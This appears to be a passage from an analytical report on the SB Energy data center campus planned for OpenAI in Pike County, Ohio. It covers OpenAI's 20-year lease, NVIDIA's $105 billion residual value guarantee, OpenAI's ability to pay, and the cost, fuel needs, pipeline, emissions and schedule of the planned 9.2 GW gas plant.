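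Investors have also continued to lend to SoftBank, though at a high cost to the company. Goswami noted healthy demand for its September bonds, which drew more than $20 billion of early interest, according to a Bloomberg report.

The $999 million loan for Austin shows that investors will finance an SB Energy data center before it opens, but it is limited evidence that the company can finance the Ohio campus. SoftBank is the tenant in Austin. The Ohio campus needs more than 150 times as much money, and its financing depends on OpenAI's promise to pay.

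SB Energy does not have to raise all the money at once. It plans to open the campus in stages from 2028, and each finished stage would bring in rent and make the next one easier to finance. SoftBank could probably support a first phase of $13 billion to $16 billion even in a poor market, especially with NVIDIA's help. But the full 8 IT-GW would require lenders to provide tens of billions of dollars a year until about 2032, so a long slump in AI investment would be more likely to leave Pike County with a much smaller campus than with no campus.

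## OpenAI's 20-year lease and NVIDIA's guarantee

SB Energy's plan to borrow for the Ohio campus depends on two promises. OpenAI has agreed to rent the data centers, and NVIDIA has agreed to cover part of the loss on about half of them if OpenAI stops paying. The companies announced both agreements on 17 August 2026. The lease is not public, but NVIDIA had to disclose its guarantee to the SEC and later published the standard form of the contract, with many terms blacked out.

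### The lease

An OpenAI affiliate will rent about 8 gigawatts of IT capacity from SB Energy for 20 years, and a parent company guarantees the affiliate's obligations. OpenAI and NVIDIA both gave the term as 20 years, but Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* gave it as ten.

OpenAI starts paying only when finished capacity becomes available, which protects it from delays. If a building's power lines came a year late, OpenAI would owe no rent on the building in the meantime, while SB Energy would already be paying interest on its construction debt.

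The companies have not published the rent, but SB Energy expects $430 billion from all its data center leases, and the Ohio campus accounts for 91 percent of the capacity. If the rent per gigawatt is the same everywhere, OpenAI will pay about $390 billion for the campus over 20 years, or $19.5 billion a year once it is full.

OpenAI also has some right to end the lease early. NVIDIA's guarantee ends if the tenant terminates the lease "in accordance with the terms thereof", and those terms are secret. They matter a great deal to lenders, because a lawful exit would leave SB Energy without its tenant or its guarantor. The lease may require OpenAI to make a large payment in that case.

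### What NVIDIA gets in return

NVIDIA (2026) reported to the SEC on 26 August that, in exchange for the guarantee, the site will use only NVIDIA's AI equipment, "subject to limited exceptions". The contract requires this for at least 20 years from the start of each lease. NVIDIA blacked out the exceptions.

It is not entirely clear how much of the campus the exclusivity covers. NVIDIA and OpenAI describe the whole site as exclusive, while The Next Web's *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI’s rent. It is backing the buildings* reports that only the first half is. The published contract applies only to the buildings NVIDIA guarantees, so any promise about the rest must be in another agreement.

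NVIDIA estimated in *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* that one generation of equipment for the first 4.25 IT-GW could require about 1.5 million chips and generate $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue. It expects OpenAI to replace the equipment several times during the 20-year lease.

SB Energy and OpenAI also need NVIDIA's written consent to change the lease or the related power agreements. If they make a change without that consent, NVIDIA is not liable for the new terms.

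### What has to happen before NVIDIA pays

NVIDIA signed a separate guarantee for each lease in the first part of the campus. The company calls these contracts residual value guaranties, meaning promises to make up part of the shortfall if an asset turns out to be worth less than an agreed minimum. A fall in the buildings' value is not enough to trigger one, however. OpenAI has to default first:

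1. OpenAI becomes insolvent, or fails to pay what it owes under the lease after the deadlines for catching up have passed. SB Energy must also have the right to end the lease and actually intend to do so.
2. SB Energy notifies NVIDIA, which has a set period to check the claim. NVIDIA has to pay certain costs during this period.
3. NVIDIA chooses what happens next. It can take over the lease itself or name another company to do so, have SB Energy look for a new tenant, have the property put up for sale, or let the lease end. It can also put off the decision for up to a year if it keeps paying certain costs.
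4. If there is still a shortfall, NVIDIA pays it.

NVIDIA can also keep the lease in effect by paying OpenAI's overdue bills before the first step is complete, but it has no obligation to do so.

As long as NVIDIA keeps paying the running costs, SB Energy must pursue the tenant's parent company and any insurance while it collects from NVIDIA. Any money it recovers from them reduces NVIDIA's maximum liability, and any that arrives after NVIDIA has paid goes to NVIDIA.

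The guarantees take effect in nine phases as SB Energy completes the buildings and the leases begin. The first phase should come in NVIDIA's fiscal year 2029, which covers most of calendar year 2028, and NVIDIA expects the last in 2030.

NVIDIA may have some exposure to unfinished buildings, although The Next Web described the guarantee as attaching only to finished ones. NVIDIA does not owe the main payment until a building has met the lease's conditions for going into service. But the contract also defines a "Pre-RFS Termination Payment" ("RFS" probably stands for "ready for service"), apparently for a lease that ends before that point. NVIDIA blacked out the amount and, it seems, the circumstances in which anyone would owe it.

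### How much NVIDIA would owe

The main payment starts from a "Guaranteed Minimum Value", set in a contract schedule for each guarantee. NVIDIA left the schedule out of its filing, but the published text shows that this value consists of data center, power supply and transmission costs. NVIDIA expects the amount it guarantees to fall over each 20-year lease.

SB Energy then has to subtract what it recovers from a new tenant or a buyer. NVIDIA described the calculation this way in the notice it filed on the day of the announcement, according to State of AI's *Nvidia Just Guaranteed $105 Billion of OpenAI's Rent* (2026). The exact formula is blacked out, but the contract defines a discount rate, which converts future rent into today's value, and a rate of return on the landlord's investment. SB Energy's expected profit may therefore affect the result.

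NVIDIA could owe at most $105 billion on all the guarantees together. The contract also sets a smaller cap on each guarantee and allows some payments beyond that cap, but it is unclear which payments.

The cap equals $24.7 billion per gigawatt of IT capacity, about a quarter more than SB Energy's average cost for its data centers. Power and transmission costs could explain the difference. The cap is only about half of the roughly $208 billion in rent that OpenAI would pay for 4.25 IT-GW over 20 years, by the estimate above. Lenders could therefore be well protected even though the guarantee leaves much of the rent uncovered.

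NVIDIA could afford such a payment at its current level of business. Its operations brought in $74.4 billion of cash in the six months to 26 July 2026, so $105 billion is less than nine months' worth. But if OpenAI failed because demand for AI had collapsed, NVIDIA would be selling far fewer chips when it had to pay.

The guarantees end automatically after 20 years, or earlier if OpenAI earns a good enough credit rating or provides a bank guarantee instead. State of AI concluded that NVIDIA is lending OpenAI a credit rating. The contract supports that view because SB Energy agreed to the lease "if and only if" NVIDIA signed the guarantee.

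### A default in small numbers

Suppose SB Energy builds a small data center with a guaranteed minimum value of $100 million. All the figures in this example are invented, and the calculation is simpler than the real formula.

For example, OpenAI might pay its rent for five years, with the minimum value falling to $80 million, and then become insolvent. If $5 million in rent and power bills came due while NVIDIA was deciding what to do, SB Energy would take the first $3 million from OpenAI's security deposit, and NVIDIA would pay the other $2 million.

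NVIDIA asks SB Energy to look for a new tenant. The final bill depends on what SB Energy finds:

| Outcome | Value recovered | Shortfall from $80 million | NVIDIA's total payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new tenant at a good rent | $90 million | None | $2 million |
| A new tenant at a lower rent | $60 million | $20 million | $22 million |
| No tenant, and a sale at a low price | $15 million | $65 million | $67 million |

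In the second case, NVIDIA would ask OpenAI to repay the $22 million. If OpenAI's creditors received 10 cents on the dollar in bankruptcy, NVIDIA would get $2.2 million and lose the remaining $19.8 million.

### OpenAI's duty to reimburse

OpenAI agreed to "reimburse and indemnify NVIDIA for any and all amounts actually paid", according to the August notice. NVIDIA would pay only if OpenAI had failed to, so State of AI argued that NVIDIA could never collect from OpenAI. NVIDIA's claim also ranks behind SB Energy's until SB Energy has received everything it is owed for the loss.

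That argument is right about insolvency, but OpenAI could also stop paying while it still had money. It might decide, for example, that it no longer needed a campus in Ohio and that its other data centers were cheaper. NVIDIA could then sue OpenAI for the full amount. The promise is probably valuable mainly because it makes it harder for OpenAI to abandon the lease at NVIDIA's expense.

### Rent, power bills or buildings?

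News reports differ on what NVIDIA guaranteed. Axios wrote that the guarantee covered up to $105 billion in "conditional lease and power payment obligations". The Next Web wrote that NVIDIA was backing the value of the buildings instead of the rent. Data Center Frontier wrote that NVIDIA was not simply guaranteeing OpenAI's rent.

NVIDIA's filing supports parts of each account. The main payment makes up the difference between the agreed minimum and the value SB Energy recovers. NVIDIA may also have to pay some of the bills that come due under the lease after a default. In its quarterly report, the company described the guarantees as limited to "defined portions of lease and power payments".

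NVIDIA's guarantee is best understood as insurance against an OpenAI default, with the payment based mainly on what the property is still worth. The Next Web's comparison to a car lease, in which someone guarantees what the car will be worth when the driver returns it, is misleading because NVIDIA owes nothing if OpenAI pays for the full 20 years. The guarantee will have expired by then, even if the buildings are worth nothing.

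### From $250 billion to $105 billion

The first reports described a much larger guarantee. *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in late July NVIDIA was considering a $250 billion backstop for the whole 10 GW campus and another $350 billion in financing for the chips. *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (Hong, 2026) reported that NVIDIA's shares fell by about 4.5 percent during the day as investors worried about circular financing. The price of insurance against an NVIDIA default reached a record that month.

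On 14 August, the Wall Street Journal reported that NVIDIA had cut the guarantee to less than $120 billion and limited it to the first phase. Investors had raised concerns about how much risk NVIDIA was taking on, according to State of AI's account of that report. Three days later, the companies signed for $105 billion.

Most of the reduction came from covering less of the campus. At the July rate per IT-GW, a guarantee for 4.25 of the 8 IT-GW would have been about $133 billion, so the smaller coverage accounts for about $117 billion of the $145 billion reduction. The rest may reflect the change in terms that The Next Web emphasized, from backing what OpenAI owes to backing the value of the buildings.

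NVIDIA could still end up close to the original figure. It has an option, at its sole discretion, to support roughly another 3.8 IT-GW in stages. At the same rate per gigawatt, that would add about $94 billion, for a total of nearly $200 billion.

NVIDIA's $105 billion guarantee is far larger than its earlier guarantees of this kind, for companies that rent out AI computing power, which have a combined maximum of $3.5 billion. Investors were still relieved, and NVIDIA's shares were near a record high on the day of the announcement. State of AI argued that the earlier report of $250 billion had made $105 billion look small.

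NVIDIA's August announcement did not include financing for the $350 billion of chips. A week earlier, NVIDIA had agreed with six financial firms, including Apollo, BlackRock and Goldman Sachs, to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors for AI computing. Some of that could pay for equipment in Ohio. The guarantee contract also allows for NVIDIA to own equipment inside OpenAI's buildings, with the right to enter and remove it. This would let NVIDIA rent chips to OpenAI, though NVIDIA has not announced that it will.

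### Is it circular financing?

Critics use the term "circular financing" for deals in which a supplier helps pay for its own sales. They worry that such sales make demand look stronger than it is, and that one company's failure could damage all the others. In Ohio, NVIDIA's guarantee helps SB Energy borrow money to construct buildings, which OpenAI fills with NVIDIA chips. NVIDIA is also investing in SB Energy.

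NVIDIA rejected the charge, saying, "No. OpenAI will pay the lease." The company compared the guarantee to the way it secures scarce parts from suppliers years ahead. It argued that land, power and buildings have become scarce too, and that the fastest-growing AI companies do not yet have the credit to obtain them alone.

The reply is correct about where the money goes. The guarantee gives OpenAI no cash to spend on chips, and NVIDIA will pay nothing if OpenAI pays its rent for 20 years. This is very different from a fake sale, in which a supplier gives its customer the purchase price and records it as revenue.

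But that leaves the main criticism, which is about risk. SB Energy would not have signed the lease without NVIDIA's guarantee, so at least some of the chip sales depend on NVIDIA being willing to take losses if its customer fails. A sale on those terms is worth less to NVIDIA than the same sale to a company that can borrow in its own name, and investors can't see the difference from revenue alone. The practice is also spreading. Google made a similar arrangement for Anthropic in July, according to The Next Web.

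Whether the risk is reasonable depends on what the campus would be worth without OpenAI. NVIDIA argues that many companies use its chips and software, so another cloud provider or AI developer could take over the space. Futurum's *NVIDIA’s Credit Support Buys Exclusivity at OpenAI’s Ohio Data Center* adds that banks know how to value land, buildings and grid connections over 30 years, while chips lose value on a schedule that only NVIDIA controls. On this view, NVIDIA has guaranteed the safer part of the project.

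The best objection, from State of AI, is that OpenAI is most likely to fail when the whole industry is in trouble, which is also when a replacement tenant would be hardest to find. No one has ever had to find a new tenant for an AI campus of several gigawatts.

Both arguments can be right, because OpenAI could fail in different ways. If it lost its customers to a competitor, the competitor would need more computing power and might want the Ohio buildings, so NVIDIA's loss would be small. If businesses decided that AI was not worth what they were paying for it, many data centers would sit empty, and a remote site in southern Ohio would not be the first choice of the few remaining tenants. The guarantee is therefore a reasonable risk if only OpenAI fails, but a dangerous one if demand falls across the AI industry, on which NVIDIA's other business already depends.

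### Can OpenAI pay?

OpenAI plans to pay the rent from revenue and money raised from investors. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (December 2026). A $70 billion figure had circulated in September, but it counted the full value of sales through partners, according to Axios's *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (October 2026).

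OpenAI also had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, when its revenue almost tripled from a year earlier to $10 billion, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (The Next Web, November 2026).

OpenAI should still be able to afford the first phase. At the estimated rate, rent on the first 800 MW would be $1.6 billion to $2 billion a year, depending on whether the 800 MW includes cooling and other overhead. That is at most 4 percent of OpenAI's current revenue, and payments don't start until 2028.

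The full campus is much harder to afford, and the rent is the smaller part of the problem:

| Yearly cost of the full campus | Rough estimate | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Rent | $19.5 billion | Same rent per gigawatt as SB Energy's average |
| Electricity | $7 billion | 10 GW all year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, not included in the rent |
| NVIDIA equipment | $56 billion to $75 billion | NVIDIA's price range, with replacement every five years |
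| Total | About $83 billion to $102 billion | |

OpenAI could not pay this from its current revenue even if it had no other expenses. NVIDIA wrote that OpenAI's existing and planned commitments come to about 12 GW of NVIDIA computing, including the first 4.25 IT-GW in Ohio. NVIDIA valued the opportunity at roughly $600 billion through 2030, when OpenAI's commitments could reach 16 GW.

The comparison with current revenue is too harsh because the campus will not be full until 2032. To keep this cost to about a third of revenue, OpenAI would need around $270 billion a year by then, which would require growth of about 32 percent a year for six years. That is far slower than its growth over the past year, but much faster than in the past two months. OpenAI could also use the chips for longer than five years, which would considerably reduce the revenue it needs.

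OpenAI can probably pay for the first few buildings in almost any scenario. To pay for all 8 IT-GW, it needs several more years of rapid growth or investors who will keep covering its losses. Lenders seem to share this view. OpenAI has no investment-grade credit rating, which would mark it as a relatively safe borrower, and SB Energy would not accept it as a tenant on this scale without a guarantor.

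### The conditions OpenAI attached

When OpenAI announced the lease, it said development would depend on "the necessary infrastructure, permits, environmental reviews, and financing being in place". It did not say whether these are formal conditions in the lease or a general warning. The difference may be small at first, because OpenAI does not pay for capacity that SB Energy has not delivered.

Infrastructure is the most serious of these conditions for the later phases, because SB Energy depends on others for the power plants and transmission lines.

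The financing condition is partly circular because lenders want a firm tenant before they lend, and OpenAI has made development depend on financing. NVIDIA's guarantee is meant to solve this for the first 4.25 IT-GW. OpenAI has also signed for the remaining 3.75 IT-GW, but SB Energy has no guarantor for that portion unless NVIDIA uses its option.

The guarantee contract also lets SB Energy and NVIDIA agree to abandon a building if OpenAI defaults before the building is ready and SB Energy decides that finishing it no longer makes economic sense. The guarantee for that building then ends.

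## The 9.2-gigawatt natural gas plant

SB Energy can open the later phases of the campus only if someone builds the power plants to run them. The US government has announced 9.2 GW of gas-fired generation, but none of it exists yet, and the developer has so far applied to build only a first phase of up to 1.77 GW, about a fifth of the total.

### The PORTS Energy Center

SB Energy calls the plant the PORTS Energy Center. The company presented its plans in late July 2026 at an open house in Waverly, the county seat, where more than 100 residents questioned staff. The first phase would have 2,000 MW of capacity and start operating by the end of 2028, according to Inside Climate News' *The Coming Out Party for the Country's Largest Gas Power Plant*. Later phases would raise the total to 10,000 MW. SB Energy expected to need about 5,000 skilled workers and 400 other staff to build the plant,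 and 110 people to run it.

The first phase is slightly smaller in the state's records. Salley found September and October filings at the Ohio Environmental Protection Agency for a gas plant of up to 1.77 GW, and Oil & Gas Watch's *Huge gas power plant and data center planned in southern Ohio* (2026) gave 1.7 GW in November. SB Energy may have rounded the figure up for its posters. At any of these sizes, the first phase would have about twice the capacity the first 800 MW data center needs.

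The plant's location took longer to settle. In a form that JBIC published in May, the developer described only a general area of about 2,000 acres, on private land and parcels in and around the old enrichment site. By July, SB Energy had a map showing the plant on 770 acres just south of the site. Dennis and Deborah Hopkins, who would see the plant from their front windows, told Inside Climate News that they had turned down an offer for their home.

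The 9.2 GW may be split among several plants. Utility Dive wrote in March of a "gas plant or plants", and SB Energy used the plural in its notice to the federal permitting program.

Before building the plant, the developer needs a certificate from the Ohio Power Siting Board and an air permit from the Ohio Environmental Protection Agency. The board has authority over the plant even if some of it stands on federal land, its spokesman Matt Butler said in New Project Media's *Details emerge on CPV, SB Energy plants in Ohio*. No one had applied for a certificate at that point. Ohio requires developers to hold a public meeting before they apply, and the July open house was probably that meeting.

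On 19 November, Oil & Gas Watch reported that Ohio regulators were considering the plant. The developer had applied for the air permit by then, but it is unclear how far the siting case had gone. A 2025 state law shortens the siting board's review to a few months for priority projects. Canary Media reported that an appeal could still add a year or more.

SB Energy's co-chief executive Rich Hossfield said construction of the first power plants would begin in 2026. Because the approvals were still pending in late November, construction can't realistically start before early 2027.

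### The other 0.8 GW

At the open house, a company official said SB Energy would itself arrange the 0.8 GW of generation that the trade deal with Japan does not cover. The company has not announced a fuel, site or date for it.

It may also be gas, since SB Energy included it in the planned total for the PORTS Energy Center. It could instead be solar farms and batteries, which SB Energy already builds. The amount equals the demand of the first data center, but that building is supposed to run largely on AEP's existing network.

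### Three kinds of turbine

A gas turbine compresses air, burns gas in it and uses the hot exhaust to drive a generator. A simple-cycle plant then releases the exhaust, which still contains more than half of the fuel's energy. A combined-cycle plant uses that heat to make steam, which drives a second turbine. It generates about 50% more electricity from the same gas, but it takes longer to build because it needs boilers, steam turbines and a cooling system.

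SB Energy's posters listed three models:

- **LM2500:** a small turbine similar to a jet engine, with an output of around 30 MW. It can start and change its output quickly.
- **6F:** a mid-sized turbine of roughly 60 to 90 MW.
- **7HA.02:** a very large turbine that produces almost 400 MW alone and about 570 MW in a combined-cycle plant, which is how SB Energy intends to use it.

The small turbines suit a data center because its electricity use can rise and fall suddenly as computers start and stop large jobs. SB Energy told the federal permitting program that it would build gas generation to "balance" this demand. The large turbines make more sense for supplying most of the power. About 16 of them in combined-cycle plants could supply all 9.2 GW.

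The company has not published how many of each model it would use in the first phase, but its emissions suggest it would probably be mostly simple-cycle. Oil & Gas Watch puts the first phase's greenhouse gas emissions at more than 9 million tons a year. If that figure assumes the 1.77 GW plant runs at full power all year, as figures in air permit applications usually do, the plant would produce about 15,500 gigawatt-hours a year and emit about 0.53 metric tons per megawatt-hour. That rate is normal for a simple-cycle plant, while a typical combined-cycle plant emits around 0.37.

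This would help SB Energy start sooner, but the plant would use more fuel per unit of electricity. It also means investors may learn little from the first phase about how the later, more complicated plants will perform.

### From reserved turbines to purchased ones

When the government announced the plant, many analysts thought getting turbines would be the main obstacle. Dennis Wamsted of the Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis, a research group that favors a shift away from fossil fuels, told Canary Media that US supply was practically sold out through 2029 or 2030. He said SB Energy could get turbines sooner if it paid other companies enough to delay their own projects.

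By May, an SB Energy spokesperson was saying that SoftBank had "reserved sufficient gas turbines from multiple sources including GE Vernova", Inside Climate News reported. A reservation usually holds a place in the manufacturer's production schedule in return for a deposit. Timothy Fox of ClearView Energy Partners, a research and consulting firm, wanted to know more, pointing out that some developers planned to use less efficient models because they could not get better ones.

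On 27 August, an SB Energy executive told the *Columbus Dispatch* that the turbines for the first phase had already been bought, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Massive OH Project Has Its Turbines; Changes the Utica Gas Math* (2026). Five days later, SB Energy told investors that the gas plants were not yet built or contracted, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of SB Energy’s IPO filing* (2026). Both statements can be true if SoftBank or one of its other companies bought the turbines before anyone signed a contract to build the plant.

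SB Energy seems to have turbines for the first phase, and the list of models suggests that it accepted some less efficient ones, which partly answers Fox's question. The remaining 7.4 GW still depends on reservations, and the company has not published delivery dates for them.

### Why gas?

The choice of gas is partly political. The Trump administration had chosen a gas plant in Ohio as one of Japan's first investments a month before it announced a data center there. The plant also fits the administration's support for fossil fuels. But gas has practical advantages for a campus that needs a lot of power day and night.

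**Nuclear power** would provide the same steady supply without carbon emissions, but much later. Meta has promised funding for reactors in Pike County that could eventually produce up to 1.2 GW, according to Scioto County Daily News' *Massive $33 Billion Natural Gas Power Plant Proposed Near Portsmouth*. That is far less than the campus needs. Large conventional reactors could supply more, but the two newest in the United States, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, took around 15 years from planning to completion. A similar project begun in 2026 would start producing power well into OpenAI's 20-year lease.

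**Solar power with batteries** is quicker to build in small pieces. Wamsted told Canary Media that it could connect to the grid much sooner than gas, and it has no fuel costs. But the size of the campus makes solar difficult. If 9.2 GW of gas plants ran at 90 percent of full power, they would supply an average of 8.3 GW. Solar farms in Ohio average about 20 percent of their maximum output, so matching that supply over a year would take around 41 GW of panels. At six acres per megawatt, the panels would cover about 250,000 acres, nearly the area of Pike County. The campus would also need enough storage to get through winter nights and several cloudy days in a row.

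The panels could be spread across several states, though, and SB Energy could have combined them with batteries and a smaller gas plant, which would have reduced its need for scarce turbines. Finding sites in Ohio might have been harder than building the solar farms. The state has blocked renewable energy projects over local objections, as Canary Media's *Ohio OKs gas plant for data centers despite local voter backlash* pointed out.

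**Power from the existing grid** is the fastest option for the first 800 MW, and OpenAI and SB Energy chose it. It could not supply the whole campus, because the region's existing power plants cannot spare 10 GW. At a manufacturers' conference in August, SB Energy's other co-chief executive, Abhijeet Sathe, promised to "generate an electron for an electron," according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *PORTS Project Shows What Big Investment Should Bring* (2026).

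Gas was a reasonable choice for several gigawatts of steady power around 2030. Using it for nearly all of the campus's power is harder to justify, because the campus would then depend on one fuel, one type of scarce equipment and a new pipeline.

### $3,590 per kilowatt

At $33 billion for 9.2 gigawatts, the plant's cost is about $3,590 per kilowatt, the measure power companies use to compare construction costs. Ric O'Connell of GridLab told Inside Climate News that this was two to three times what a combined-cycle plant had cost two years earlier, and he blamed rising prices for key components.

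Other planned gas plants in Ohio support his point that costs have risen, but their prices vary widely. The Southern Ohio Diversification Initiative's *Combined Cycle Gas Turbine (CCGT) Facility* (2019) proposed a 1 GW plant at the Portsmouth site for $900 million. In August 2026 the state approved a $2 billion plant in Carroll County, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Ohio OKs First Non-Data-Center Gas Plant Since 2019 in Carroll Co* (2026). Marcellus Drilling News' *Bluegrass Power Plans $3B Gas-Fired Plant in Fayette County, OH* puts the cost of an 800 MW off-grid plant there at $2.5 billion to $3 billion.

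| Plant | Capacity | Cost | Cost per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth site, 2019 proposal | 1,000 MW | $0.9 billion | $900 |
| Chestnut Run, Carroll County | 1,300 MW | $2 billion | $1,540 |
| Bluegrass Power, Fayette County | 800 MW | $2.5 billion to $3 billion | $3,130 to $3,750 |
| Planned 9.2 GW in Pike County | 9,200 MW | $33 billion | $3,590 |

The Fayette County plant shows that SB Energy's price is not unheard of for a data center or factory developer in a hurry. But that price is still more than twice Chestnut Run's, and a project this large might have been able to negotiate discounts.

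The $33 billion may cover more than the plant. According to *JBIC leads US$1.89 billion loan for US gas project* (Marray, 2026), the first Japanese loan was for an initiative that includes "transmission infrastructure" as well as gas plants. If the $33 billion also covers pipelines or power lines, the plant costs less per kilowatt than the figure in the table.

If the owner paid back the construction cost over 20 years at 5 percent interest and ran the plant at 90 percent of full power, construction would add about 3.6 cents to the cost of each kilowatt-hour. At Chestnut Run's construction price, it would add 1.6 cents, a difference of around $1.5 billion a year for the full 9.2 GW. This estimate leaves out the US government's half of the income, which would considerably raise the price the plant has to charge.

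O'Connell argued that existing gas, coal and nuclear plants, and wind and solar power with batteries, would all provide cheaper electricity. He is probably right, but the extra cost may not matter much to OpenAI. An extra $1.5 billion a year is small next to the tens of billions the company would spend on chips for the campus, and a year's delay would cost it far more. O'Connell himself thought AI companies were willing to pay so much that there would be "stupid stuff happening". The high price matters more for a future owner, who might have to sell the power to ordinary customers if the AI companies left.

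### How much gas it would burn

Fox estimated that a 9.2 GW plant running 90 percent of the time would burn 1.2 billion cubic feet of gas a day. Jimmy Stewart, president of the Ohio Gas Association, gave Canary Media the same figure. Ohio produced 5.9 billion cubic feet a day in 2024, so the plant would use about a fifth of the state's output.

The calculation starts with the electricity. Running at 90 percent, the plant would produce about 199 million kilowatt-hours a day. A cubic foot of gas contains roughly 0.3 kilowatt-hours of energy, and a good combined-cycle plant turns about 55 percent of that into electricity:

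199 million ÷ 0.55 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 1.2 billion cubic feet

AllMind's *Massive data center, natural gas power plant planned for Southern Ohio*, an automated news summary, gives a higher estimate of 1.7 billion to 2.1 billion cubic feet of gas a day. That would be right for a plant that ran at full power all day and turned only 35 to 43 percent of the gas's energy into electricity, as simple-cycle turbines do. The earlier, lower estimate is more realistic for the finished plant if most of it is combined-cycle.

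The first phase seems to be less efficient than the full plant. It would have a fifth of the capacity, but its 9 million tons of greenhouse gases would come from burning about 0.4 billion cubic feet of gas a day, a third of Fox's estimate for the full plant.

Ohio has enough gas. Stewart noted that the state already exports much of what it produces, and that its power plants can also buy from elsewhere. In Columbus Free Press' *Testimony and Commenting Workshop* (2026), the campaign group Save Ohio Parks counted 12 other data center gas plants, totaling 5.3 GW, that companies had proposed or the state had approved within a year. At Fox's rate, those plants and the one in Pike County would together use about a third of Ohio's 2024 gas output if developers built them all. Mike Hogan of the Regulatory Assistance Project, a nonprofit that advises energy regulators, expects demand like this to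 raise the public's heating and electricity bills.

The plant's owner would also be exposed to gas prices. At an assumed price of $4 per thousand cubic feet, fuel for the full plant would cost about $1.75 billion a year. Each $1 increase in that price would add about $440 million a year.

### A new pipeline

The eight-inch gas line that now serves the old enrichment site runs about 21 miles to the nearest main line. According to the Southern Ohio Diversification Initiative's 2019 fact sheet, it can carry 19,762 cubic feet of gas a minute, or about 28 million cubic feet a day. The plant's first phase could burn 14 times that amount, and the full plant more than 40 times.

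Fox raised this problem in the spring, when no one had filed plans for a gas line. Salley reported in October that a proposal for a 33-mile pipeline had since appeared in the state's records. The developer still needs approval for the route, access to the land along it and contracts with gas suppliers.

The pipeline could easily become the slowest part of the first phase, because a delay at one property can hold up an entire line. Finished turbines cannot run without fuel. Some gas plants keep diesel on site for emergencies, but burning it for months would be very expensive and polluting.

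### Emissions

Estimates of the full plant's emissions range from 16 million to more than 20 million metric tons of carbon dioxide a year. Insurance Journal reported two of them. Helen Kou of the research firm BloombergNEF calculated 19.4 million tons, assuming typical combined-cycle turbines producing 65 percent of their maximum output. The Rhodium Group, another research firm, estimated 16.2 million, which would fit a similar plant producing about 54 percent. For comparison, the James H. Miller Jr. coal plant in Alabama, one of the country's largest emitters, released 16.6 million tons in 2023.

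| Source of the estimate | What it covers | Yearly emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Oil & Gas Watch | First phase, 1.7 GW | More than 9 million tons of greenhouse gases |
| Rhodium Group | 9.2 GW | 16.2 million metric tons of carbon dioxide |
| BloombergNEF | 9.2 GW producing 65 percent of its maximum | 19.4 million metric tons of carbon dioxide |
| Energy Innovation | Methane leaks from supplying 9.2 GW | Equivalent to 26 million metric tons of carbon dioxide |
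| Save Ohio Parks | 9.2 GW and 5.3 GW of other gas plants at full operation | 84.3 million tons of greenhouse gases |

The first phase's emissions in this table are surprisingly high, at almost half of BloombergNEF's total for less than a fifth of the capacity. This is partly because permit applicants usually report the most a plant could emit, while the research firms estimated emissions in a normal year. Much of the remaining difference comes from the simple-cycle turbines. BloombergNEF's combined-cycle plant would emit about 30 million tons if it ran at full power all year.

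The methane figure comes from Eric Gimon of Energy Innovation, a climate policy research firm. Methane is the main ingredient of natural gas, and some of it escapes from wells and pipelines before anyone burns it. It warms the planet about 80 times as much as carbon dioxide over 20 years, but only about 30 times as much over a century. If Gimon used the 20-year comparison, leaks equivalent to 26 million tons of carbon dioxide would mean that roughly 4 percent of the plant's gas escaped. Over a century, the same leaks would be equivalent to about 10 million tons. Either amount would add substantially to the plant's emissions, but Gimon's figure can't be reliably added to the others without knowing which comparison he used.

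Save Ohio Parks' figure is the least plausible. Even if all the plants ran at full power all year, it would mean emissions of 0.66 tons per megawatt-hour, more than modern gas turbines normally emit. The group may have included methane leaks.

The plant might reduce emissions elsewhere if it replaced coal power. BloombergNEF's Nathalie Limandibhratha thought this unlikely, since data centers were adding demand faster than companies could build power plants. The campus itself is expected to use nearly all of the plant's electricity.

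The plant would also release pollutants that harm people nearby. Oil & Gas Watch puts the first phase's emissions at nearly 2,400 tons a year of pollutants covered by federal air quality standards, including those that form smog and soot. In March, Gimon estimated that the whole plant would emit 300 to 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides, one of these pollutants. The totals are not directly comparable, but his lower figure now looks optimistic for a plant with so many simple-cycle turbines.

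About 54 percent of the people living within three miles have low incomes, according to Oil & Gas Watch, and the state health department ranks the county's cancer rate ninth in Ohio. Both facts help explain why residents such as Gina Doyle, who has campaigned for years over illness near the enrichment plant, oppose another large source of pollution, but neither is evidence of what the new pollution would do.

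No federal rule is likely to limit the plant's carbon dioxide soon. In February 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency scrapped the policy underlying its greenhouse gas rules. A later government could restore limits, and the owner might then have to run the plant less or add equipment to capture carbon. Competitive Power Ventures is designing its planned 1,450 MW plant in Fayette County to allow for carbon capture equipment. SB Energy has not announced anything similar.

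### Can the first phase open in 2028?

Susan Tierney, a former regulator now at the consulting firm Analysis Group, told Inside Climate News in the spring that she found it difficult to imagine the project being finished by January 2029. The developer now promises only the first phase of the 9.2 GW by then, and OpenAI does not expect the campus to be complete until 2032.

Construction of the first phase would have to take less than two years to meet SB Energy's end-of-2028 target. Competitive Power Ventures expects its combined-cycle plant to take three and a half years, and the Southern Ohio Diversification Initiative gave 30 months as typical for a 1 GW plant. Simple-cycle plants are faster to build, so SB Energy's target is possible if the turbines have been secured. The schedule leaves almost no time for a permit appeal or a pipeline delay.

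Workers may also be scarce. Wamsted warned in March that data centers and other energy projects were already competing for the same skilled people. SB Energy's figure of 5,000 skilled workers covers only the gas plant. SoftBank estimates 35,000 construction jobs for the whole project, more than the population of Pike County.

Tierney also worried about finding a safe and reliable water supply in an area with a history of nuclear contamination. Simple-cycle turbines need little water, but steam plants need a lot. The Southern Ohio Diversification Initiative estimated about 8 million gallons a day in summer for 1 GW with a cooling tower. At that rate, 9.2 GW would need about 74 million gallons a day, almost twice what the site's two well fields can supply. Air cooling would solve most of this problem, but it costs more and works less well on hot days. Water supply therefore matters little for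 the first phase but could affect the later ones.

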